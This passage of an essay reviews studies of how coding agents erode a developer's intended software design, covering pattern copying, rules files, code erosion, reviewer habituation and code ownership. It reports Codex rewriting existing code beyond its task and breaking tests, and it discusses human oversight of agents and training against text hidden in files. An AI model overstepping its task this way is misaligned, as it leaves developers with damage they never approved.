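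In eight requests that the researchers could analyse this way, the students voiced 38 intentions but typed only 27. They left out some explicit requirements, such as that images should load immediately. If developers also leave out design constraints, an assistant may sometimes seem to ignore a rule that the developer never gave it.

The students also pointed out 92 problems aloud. For 34 of these (37%), they never made a later positive comment indicating that the problem was solved. There were 42 moments when a student put something off or accepted it as it was, with remarks such as "we will leave it for now". Such moments became more common late in the sessions. One student said they had run out of time because of a full-time job.

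These recordings show a few students doing visual design, and the researchers used AI to help classify what happened. The students also talked less as the sessions went on, so their silence doesn't prove that they had stopped evaluating the result. Still, some students saw a problem, said so and moved on, which neither complacency nor automation bias fully explains.

Developers who use coding agents on real projects often object to what the agents do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The developers interrupted the agent, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about half of all turns, which makes it unlikely that developers simply accept whatever an agent produces.

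Developers kept a larger share of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code (the code saved to the project's history), 65.0% of the lines it produced made it into the project, compared with 55.9% when the developer and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could reflect better code or less scrutiny. They also didn't separate objections to structure from objections to behaviour, so developers who rejected broken pages may still have accepted misplaced queries.

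## How accepted structure shapes the code written afterwards

When the developer accepts the overdue page, the misplaced query stays in the codebase after the conversation ends. Within a session, the assistant can keep relying on an early assumption even after the developer corrects it. Code based on that assumption can also influence later sessions, which start without the developer's objections in context.

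### Existing code as an instruction

Before adding a page to the invoicing service, an agent normally reads a few similar pages, which makes it more likely to give the new page the same structure. The instruction in Claude Code's system prompt to imitate existing code also makes this more likely.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strong the effect is. They built a small web service with three endpoints for tasks and three for projects (an endpoint is a function that answers one kind of web request). They then had agents add another endpoint for tasks, which could be written in either of two ways without failing any tests. For example, an endpoint could build its own error response, or it could pass the error to a central handler, much as the third invoicing constraint requires. They tested six such pairs of options, most of them about small matters such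 as names and data formats, with two models in Claude Code and two in Codex.

With no existing endpoints to copy, all four agents defaulted to the same option in each pair of options and used it in 359 of 360 runs. When every existing endpoint used the other option, the agents switched to it, again in 359 of 360 runs. The request in the runs with code to copy included an instruction to follow existing conventions, which partly explains the switch.

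The results for error handling show what happens when a project is inconsistent. The agents' default was to build the response in the endpoint itself. All three project endpoints did the same in these runs, and the researchers varied only the task endpoints:

| Existing task endpoints that use the central handler | New endpoints that use it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 of 60 |
| 1 of 3 | 27 of 60 |
| 2 of 3 | 42 of 60 |
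| 3 of 3 | 60 of 60 |

When all three task endpoints used the central error handler, every new endpoint did too. When one of the three handled its own errors, so did 18 of 60 new endpoints, and when two did, the number rose to 33. In a real project, each of those new endpoints would become another example for the next session. The numbers depend on which existing endpoints handle their own errors, so they can't be taken as general odds.

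Agents mostly copied code that dealt with the same kind of data. Across all six pairs, they adopted an option 96% of the time when only the three task endpoints used it, but 4% of the time when only the three project endpoints did. It also mattered which task endpoint used the option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied one naming style in 11 of 15 runs when only the endpoint that lists tasks used it, but never when the other two task endpoints used it instead. The new endpoint also retrieved a task, so the agent may have copied the file most similar to the one it was writing.

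If architecture works the same way, an assistant is most likely to copy the overdue page's query into other pages that list invoices, such as the payment reminders, even if the rest of the service follows the constraint. The agents also copied good examples. They never used the central handler by default, but always used it when the three nearest endpoints did. A developer who insists on the right structure in the first few pages may therefore have less to correct later.

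The effect also appeared in four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript. All 945 working endpoints that the researchers could classify handled errors the same way as the nearby code. For the other choice they tested there, how to package a response, 85% matched the nearby code.

### When the rules file and the code disagree

Experiments have found that agents usually follow a specific rule in the rules file even when all the existing code contradicts it. *ContextCov*, an earlier paper, had reported that agents often imitate local patterns that conflict with a project's documented standards.

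When Zhu and colleagues added a rule to the rules file that required the opposite of what the six endpoints did, agents followed it in all 60 runs. In the open-source projects, a similar rule raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. In another test, a rule that explicitly took precedence over existing code worked in 59 of 60 runs, while an example of the wanted code worked in 38.

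Ordinary rules can have the same effect even when nothing states that they take precedence. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file contained one convention and the code consistently used another. In one project, the rule was to report progress with `print`, but every module used a logging library. When agents added a feature to each project, 90.1% of their choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code.

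Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex went further and rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the agent software presenting the rules file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. Companies train models to give such output less authority, so that text hidden in a file can't take over the agent. Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91.4%. This result fits their explanation, but a clear statement about precedence might work whatever the cause.

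Following written rules this closely is a problem when a rule is out of date. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found that agents followed the written standard rather than the code that contradicted it in all 39 trials, even when that meant writing worse code. In one case that Xu and Wu describe, an old rule called for floating-point numbers for amounts of money, which can cause rounding errors. The agents followed the rule even though the existing code used whole cents.

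The agents in Saebo and colleagues' study did break some written rules, but mostly when comments in the code contained arguments against those rules. In the newer experiments, the existing code departed from the rules but contained no arguments against them.

Data from real projects is limited. Ghimire and Damian found that when dependency rules didn't match a project from the start, the mismatch usually came from older code. New violations were rare, with 0.29% of agent-assisted commits breaking a rule, compared with 0.16% of others. There were only 14 violations in 7,480 commits, so the difference could be due to chance. The low rates are also hard to interpret, because in many commits there was probably no reason to cross the boundary in question.

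The developer's choice about the overdue page therefore matters most if the storage constraint isn't in the rules file. Later agents will probably follow the constraint if it's in the file, despite the misplaced query, but if the developer stated it only in conversation, the next agent may have only the query to guide it. A rules file can't cover everything, so much of the structure will depend on existing code even in a well-documented project.

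### Copying what the agent can recognise as wrong

Agents copy bad code even when they can tell that it is bad. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested this on 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code from a place where the project once had a memory flaw and had agents write the missing part. Similar code elsewhere in the project either had the necessary safety check or lacked it. The researchers then attacked the finished program to see whether the flaw was back.

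The share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse in that condition. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications in a project that already contained unrelated applications. When those applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure results was only 3.4 points lower than when there were no other applications. The two figures come from different comparisons, but a weaker effect from unrelated applications would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents copy mostly from closely related code.

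When the researchers asked the agents to review their insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, they attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. An agent's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the experiment had already shown that changing the other code changed the result. Telling agents to be careful about security or about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

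A query in the web part is a mistake only because this developer wants queries somewhere else, whereas a missing safety check is a mistake in any project. An agent therefore has even less reason to avoid copying the query.

### Agents that extend their own code

The experiments so far cover a single change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens over many changes by having agents build programs and then extend them repeatedly. It has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. The agent then has to add support for two more languages, search by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally support for three more languages. An agent that writes the first version only for Python will have a lot to rewrite.

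The researchers specified what each program should do but not how to structure it, and nobody reviewed or corrected the code. Agents started each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, so they could learn about their previous decisions only from the files.

They measured the quality of the code in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. The researchers combine this with the function's length to get its "mass":

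mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code ÷ all lines

A line that does both counts once.

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 12, and six 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120. The six small ones together have a mass of 6 × 4 × √25 = 120.

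erosion = 120 ÷ (120 + 120) = 0.50

An agent then adds a feature by putting more branches into the large function, which grows to 144 lines with a complexity of 20. Its mass is now 20 × √144 = 240.

erosion = 240 ÷ (240 + 120) = 0.67

If the agent had put the same additional mass into new small functions, erosion would have fallen to 120 ÷ 360 = 0.33.

The cutoff can exaggerate small changes. If the large function had started with a complexity of 10, erosion would have been zero, and one more `if` would have raised it to about 0.48. This affects averages over many programs less, but a jump in a single small program may mean very little.

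### How fast the code got worse

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a resource-management tool whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the formula above, its mass increased about 18-fold. The first version read command-line options with a standard library, but the last used a hand-written loop that repeated the same two branches for each of seven options, where one shared helper function would have been enough.

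The researchers compared these programs with 473 open-source Python repositories:

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The 53% comes from the 196 repositories with a reported change over time. A "step" in the agents' column was a major extension of a new program, while in the repositories' column it was the interval between two sampled commits. The repositories are also a selected group, because maintained projects are the ones that survived. The comparison shows that the agents' code looks worse than typical maintained code, but no human programmers attempted the same 36 problems.

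Better instructions improved code quality at the start. One prompt warned the agent against huge functions, deep nesting and other bad habits, and reduced average erosion from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5. Another required a plan before any code and helped less. With these prompts, quality still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, about as fast as without them. The one exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over time with the first prompt. Agents given these prompts also cost 12.1% more to run on average and fully passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

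There is little evidence that erosion itself made the agents fail. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, fully passed 14.8% of checkpoints. But a program's erosion had almost no correlation with the agent's success at the next checkpoint (−0.018), and its correlation with the cost of that checkpoint was 0.167. The number of lines in the program correlated more strongly with both success (−0.212) and cost (0.502).

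Erosion also doesn't measure whether code follows a particular developer's design. The function for the overdue page has no branches, so its complexity is 1, and its misplaced query doesn't raise erosion. A program could break the first invoicing constraint on every page and still have an erosion of zero. SlopCodeBench therefore shows how an agent's own structural choices accumulate when nobody objects to them, which is only part of losing control of a design.

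### Whether newer models erode less

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* is a leaderboard with results for newer models. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

| Model | Effort | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 |
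| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Code from newer models doesn't consistently erode less. Anthropic's models have improved, at least when they reason for longer. Code from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol erodes more than code from the older GPT 5.5, although Astra's is much less repetitive. For Opus 5.5, the effort setting makes about as much difference as a new model generation, but the higher setting costs $4.17 per checkpoint instead of $0.99.

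These are average levels, so they don't show whether the newer models' code gets worse more slowly. The comparison is also imperfect because the leaderboard doesn't label the prompts. GPT 5.4 appears three times with very different scores, which match the three prompts in the original paper, and some of the newer entries could also come from different prompts.

### When a developer is involved

Human guidance doesn't necessarily prevent these problems. In Kashif's study, a person guided Cursor through ten projects feature by feature. The projects mostly worked, but the analysis tool CodeScene found 1,305 design issues in them (about 8 per 1,000 lines), and another tool, SonarQube, found 3,193 (about 19 per 1,000 lines). The tools agreed on only 133 issues, so the totals depend heavily on what each tool counts. Kashif examined the finished projects and had no comparison group, so the figures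 don't show whether early problems led to later ones.

Kashif also cites a study by He and colleagues that tracked GitHub projects that adopted Cursor and compared them with similar ones that didn't. Adopters worked faster for a while, but the increase in code complexity and tool warnings lasted. By contrast, the study of Java projects that Ghimire and Damian cite found no change in architectural smells after developers adopted agents. Both results could be right, since functions can become more complicated without changing how the program's parts depend on each other.

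SlopCodeBench also reports that erosion typically rose by only 0.014 in the 321 human repositories with enough commits from both before and after January 2024. Many developers were using assistants by then, but the researchers didn't know which of these projects had used them, or how much.

### Trying to restructure the program later

Controlling a design includes being able to reverse departures from it, which can become harder as more code depends on them. In a Hacker News discussion (May 2026), the user dropbox_miner described trying to rescue k10s, a program built with Claude over about seven months and 30 sessions. The developer hadn't designed an architecture and, according to a passage quoted by another participant, had never sat down and read the code.

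The program had ended up with a "god object", a single component that does far too much and that much of the program depends on. Claude explained the code well when asked, so the developer tried three or four times to refactor it, which means improving the structure without changing what the program does. Each attempt caused faults that were harder to track down than the old ones and used up the day's Claude allowance before the program was stable. The developer decided to rewrite the program from scratch, this time with a design.

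This is one person's account, and k10s had no intended architecture to lose. Another participant pointed out that good tests should have made refactoring safer. Someone else thought assistants had become much better at architecture since the project began. Still, when the developer had found the problem and wanted to fix it, an assistant could explain the structure but couldn't safely change it.

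A participant with a clear design had a related problem. An automatic check in their project banned code outside one folder from querying certain database tables, much like the first invoicing constraint. They had an agent move the misplaced queries, which seemed to work at first, but on closer reading some of the new queries differed slightly from the old ones, for example in how they limited or sorted the results. Agents reviewing the code could fix some of the differences, but the participant never trusted the result and went back to a script that rewrites code by fixed rules.

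The same could happen to the invoicing developer who accepts twenty misplaced queries and plans to move them all at once. An automatic check can confirm that all the queries have moved to the storage module, but someone still has to verify that each page lists the same invoices as before.

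## Whether developers check less as they gain experience

The invoicing developer who spots a misplaced query in the first week might approve a similar one unread six months later. By then, the project would also contain more departures from the intended design for the assistant to copy. Zhou and colleagues observed biases in one-hour sessions, which are too short to show a change that would take months to develop.

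### Two explanations that leave the same record

Complacency and justified trust can both make developers check less over time. The difference is whether the assistant is reliable enough to warrant it.

Approval records alone can't tell these apart. In an invented example, a reviewer looks at 100 changes from an agent, of which 10 are faulty. The reviewer catches 8 of those, comments once on each, and approves everything else. Some months later, either the agent has improved or the reviewer has become careless:

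| | At first | Later, if the agent improved | Later, if the reviewer became careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Faults caught, with one comment each | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Changes approved | 92 | 97 | 97 |
| Faulty changes approved | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Approvals rise from 92 to 97 and comments fall from 8 to 3 whether developers check less or fewer changes are faulty. To tell which happened, researchers need to know how many changes were faulty. They could plant known faults at random points and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them as they gain experience. They could also track the defects that turn up later in approved changes.

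Even a falling catch rate doesn't prove complacency, because checking less may be sensible. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people working in a flight simulator should ideally look at the one automated task, and compares this with earlier data. Participants with highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently overall, but they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit complacency.

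Experience doesn't reliably prevent complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found it among experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't overcome it.

### Reviewers who approved more and commented less

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed individual reviewers of agent-written code. They used AIDev, a public dataset of changes that coding agents submitted to open-source projects on GitHub, covering about seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these changes, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Reviewers could approve a change, request revisions or just comment.

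The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups, or deciles, by how many agent-written changes the person had already reviewed:

| Experience decile | Reviews that approved the change | Reviews that requested changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 27.9% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| 7 | 32.6% | 7.3% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 6.9% |
| 10 (latest) | 42.4% | 5.6% |

Yu and colleagues also compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, a smaller difference because each half averages over a wide range of experience. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

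Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 per review in the first decile to 0.79 in the last. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up with the same 400 reviewers, found that the comments themselves had hardly changed. They averaged 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the last, and they referred to specific code about as often. Reviewers may have read some changes closely and skimmed others, or they may have found fewer problems.

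In the original paper, Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers put in less effort after repeated good experiences. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to reduce their comments more (rank correlation −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents appropriately would have approved more changes but inspected them as closely as before.

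This argument is weaker than it looks. Reviewers often comment because they object to something, so those who find fewer faults will approve more and comment less even if they read every line. And if their trust in the assistant is justified, they have good reason to inspect less.

The approval rate is also a share of reviews, not of changes. If a reviewer comments twice on a change before approving it, one review in three is an approval. If the next change needs only one round of comments, one review in two is an approval. The rate rises even though the reviewer approved both changes.

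### What the controls rule out

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in approval, including that something changed for everyone during 2025, whatever their experience. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from experience and date. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of the reviewers, while the date had almost no effect on average. But the two effects are hard to separate for any one person, and can't be separated at all if that person reviews at a steady pace. Someone who reviews two changes every week, for example, always reaches the twentieth in the tenth week. The typical reviewer in the dataset also had only 17 reviews, which is little data for telling the effects apart.

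The median number of lines in the agents' changes stayed about the same from month to month, which rules out shorter changes as the explanation. The later changes may still have been better or simpler at the same length.

General leniency among reviewers can't explain the rise in approvals of agents' changes, because approvals of human-written changes fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. Between January and June, the approval rate for these changes fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. The rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% to about 10 points above the June rate for human-written ones. Either complacency about agents or better code from agents would produce this pattern.

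A comparison between agents comes closer to testing whether the code improved. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (9 to 10 points). An improvement in only one agent wouldn't explain this, but all three received updates during 2025, so better code could still be the reason. Yu and colleagues also warn that hardly any reviewers had reviewed several agents often enough for a direct comparison.

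The median time between a change being opened and being reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier halves to 13.5 hours in their later ones. The longer wait doesn't show that reviewers stayed careful, because the measure includes the time before they started reading, and nobody recorded how long they read. A reviewer who leaves a change overnight and then glances at it for a minute has a longer waiting time than one who starts at once and reads for an hour. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog or given routine agent changes lower priority.

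### Whether the agents' code got better

Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, supplies part of the missing information. He followed merged changes, meaning those that projects had accepted, from the same dataset for 90 days and counted how often projects appeared to revert them:

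| Who wrote the change | Reverted within 90 days | Rise in reviewers' approval rate, from Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 12.5% | 9.1 points |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.8 points |
| Codex | 6.1% | 1.8 points |
| Humans | 11.5% | Not measured this way |

Approval rose most for Copilot, whereas one might expect it to have risen most for Codex if it simply followed quality. This may suggest complacency, but Copilot's code could also have been improving from a low level while Codex's was good from the start. Kraishan reports only one revert rate for the whole period, which can't show whether quality changed. The approval figure for Codex is also very uncertain because it comes from only 51 reviewers.

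The revert rates are also rough. Kraishan looked for later commits that touched the change's most-edited file and had a message suggesting a revert, so some of those commits may have undone a different change. All of these changes had already been merged, so the rates partly depend on how strict the reviewers were.

Agents' code may also need more repair even when no one reverts it. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 projects for about a year and found that developers and agents made corrective changes to agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate than to human-written ones. In projects that merged more changes without review, agent-written code also needed more maintenance relative to human-written code, about 6% more for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. This fits with review catching problems, but it compares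 different projects, not the same reviewers before and after they gained experience.

Researchers would have to agree on how to count later repairs before using them to judge reviewers. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied several published methods to one dataset and found that the higher rate of corrective maintenance for agent code depended on how they classified the purpose of each later change. Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.

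### Interrupting instead of approving each step

These reviewers saw finished changes, whereas a developer steering an agent can also intervene while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

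Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. They let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

Letting an agent finish and then reading all its changes together is a reasonable way to supervise it. This may work better for checking architecture than approving edits one by one, because a developer who sees only a few lines at a time can miss that a new page bypasses the storage module. Developers who approve actions automatically may therefore still read the code before accepting it.

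But the higher interruption rate isn't good evidence of closer monitoring. A developer who approves each step can refuse a bad edit when the agent asks, while one who has switched to automatic approval has to interrupt, so the same objection counts as a refusal in the first case and an interruption in the second. Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt led to about 12 actions when the user seemed expert at the task, compared with 5 for novices. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if experienced users' turns are similarly longer, they may not interrupt any more often per action.

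Anthropic notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that the default setting makes new users more likely to approve each action. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months of signing up are also unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

In 32% of interruptions, users provided missing technical context or corrections. Users also interrupted because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%). Anthropic doesn't report how many interruptions were about the structure of the code.

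Anthropic's own staff intervened less often between August and December 2025, falling from an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is what we would expect if their growing trust were justified, at least for completing tasks. But Claude classified which sessions had succeeded, and a successful session can still leave a query in the wrong part of the code.

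Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, reports the closest thing to a planted-fault test. During a coding study, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous one, and 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

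The planted request was dangerous whenever it appeared, so better behaviour by the agent can't explain this decline. But after dozens of harmless requests, the testers had some reason to expect another, and they weren't risking their own projects. The decline happened within a single session, so it shows that attention to repeated requests can fade quickly, but not that developers read code less carefully after months of use.

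According to Anthropic, users in ordinary use approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions have used the automatic check by default. The earlier figures on automatic approval therefore date from when users had to turn it on themselves.

### Whether careful code reviewers also check actions

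Some developers may be more careful than others in everything they check. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months, most of them recruited through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific. Participants reported how carefully they reviewed generated code and how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, such as running risky commands, reading sensitive files or connecting to outside services.

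Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 respondents who said they were careful with all or most of the agent's code, 61% often let some type of action through without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

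Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were an exception. For four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files, they less often gave approval without checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. It's also possible that people who inspect diffs are more careful anyway.

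A developer trying to protect an architecture can sensibly approve an agent's file edits without close review, provided they read the finished change. They can still find a misplaced query in the diff, whereas a command that deletes data may leave nothing in the code to find.

Many respondents found that last part difficult. Fifty-five percent had trouble reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers know they are accepting code they haven't properly checked, so neither complacency nor justified trust describes them well.

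The survey also gives some support to Anthropic's idea of active monitoring. Most respondents (57%) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). At least some of these objections probably concern structure.

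However, respondents were describing their own habits and may have overstated how carefully they work. Wu and colleagues also surveyed them only once, so the results can't show whether anyone had become less careful. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. Some said they had become less cautious and others said they spent more time on verification, but those who answered both surveys shifted towards verification overall. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), heavier users trusted agents somewhat more but were no less worried about relying on them too much.

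### Approving a change is not approving an architecture

None of these researchers measured whether developers notice departures from their own design. The open-source reviewers may not have had a design of their own in mind, and the records don't show whether the changes they approved followed one. A reviewer can inspect the overdue page carefully, confirm that it lists the right invoices and approve it without considering where in the code the query belongs.

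Developers may also leave structural decisions to the agent without thinking of them as important. Anthropic used a model to classify who made each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as what code to write and which files to change. The decision to put a query in the web part would probably count as execution, so a developer could make most of the planning decisions and still leave much of the structure to the agent.

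A departure can also be spread over several changes. Suppose an assistant makes four changes to the invoicing service over a month:

1. It adds a function to the web part that colours an invoice red if payment is more than 30 days late.
2. It uses the same function to decide which customers get a reminder.
3. It adds a late fee to the reminder, calculated in the same file.
4. It lets staff change the 30 days on a settings page.

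Each change is short, works correctly and makes sense given the previous one. But the web part now contains the rules for who owes a late fee and how much, although the developer's design was meant to keep such rules out of it. The developer could have objected to the third change only by stopping to ask where the late fee rules belong.

Yu and colleagues would count this as four approvals with no comments. Anthropic would count no interruptions, and Kraishan would find no reverts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the developer could truthfully say they had carefully reviewed all the code.

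## What owning a software design requires

A developer might approve four sensible changes to the invoicing service and end up with late-fee rules in the web part. They will probably still call the service "my program", but whether that's true depends on what it means to own a design.

### Four meanings of ownership

People use the word for at least four things:

- authority to decide: the owner settles how the program is divided and what may depend on what
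- knowledge of the reasons: the owner can explain why the design is the way it is
- responsibility for the results: the owner has to answer for the program when it fails
- legal title: the owner holds the copyright in the code

Different people often hold these parts of ownership. In a large company, an architect may decide the structure, the programmers may know the reasons for it, a manager answers for failures, and the company has the copyright. The invoicing developer started with the first three.

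Suppose a year later an agent adds a bank import. The import writes each payment to the `payments` table but doesn't update the `paid` column, which the late-fee rule in the web part still reads. A customer who has paid in full gets charged a late fee and complains. The company asks the developer for an explanation, so the developer is still responsible. But they can't say why the web part calculates late fees or why the program tracks payment in three places, because nobody deliberately chose either.

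The developer still has formal authority over the design, since they could have rejected every one of those changes and can order a different structure today. But to use that authority, they need to know where the late-fee rules are, what depends on them, and whether a proposed repair removes the cause of the complaint or adds a fourth record of payment. If they can't tell, they'll approve whatever makes the complaint go away, and the assistant will have decided the design again. Controlling a design therefore requires both authority and knowledge, and being responsible for the program doesn't give a developer either one.

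Legal title has little to do with controlling a design. A company can hold the copyright in code that nobody there understands, and a developer can control a design without any right to stop others copying it. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The applicant had named a machine as the only author of a picture, so the court didn't decide how much a person must steer an AI to count as the author. The US Copyright Office had concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. People can still have rights in what they contribute themselves, such as code they wrote or a creative arrangement of generated material. A program's structure has limited protection even when a person designs it,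 because copyright doesn't cover ideas, systems or methods of operation. Since *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), many courts have also disregarded structure that efficiency or outside requirements dictate. A rule like "only the storage module queries the database" is probably too general for anyone to own.

### Naur's theory of programming

The best-known argument for the importance of knowledge comes from *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions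 about it.

Naur thought that programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how each part of it relates to the real world, say why each part is the way it is, and see how a requested change resembles what the program already does. He thought the program's documentation couldn't replace these abilities.

The last of these matters most for steering. Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the correct behavior. Some of those ways fit the theory and others are patches, but only someone who has the theory can tell which is which. The two versions of the overdue page differ in this way.

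His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Yet in several major cases they proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure already offered, which the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted the problems at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but all kinds of additions had made it ineffective.

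The agent that Yan and colleagues observed did something similar. It wrote a module for a neural network, then bypassed that module when assembling the program.

Naur believed that better documentation couldn't solve this, even in principle, because nobody can write down the criteria for seeing that a new demand resembles an old one, any more than for recognising a face or a tune. He concluded that a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone. He advised giving the new team the original problem to solve from scratch.

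This is a lot to conclude from a few cases. Besides the compiler, Naur describes an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults relied almost entirely on the annotated code and their own knowledge. He claims only that "certain kinds of large programs" depend on such knowledge. Documentation and advice were enough for the second group to produce a working compiler, but the later programmers lost the design.

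### Cognitive debt

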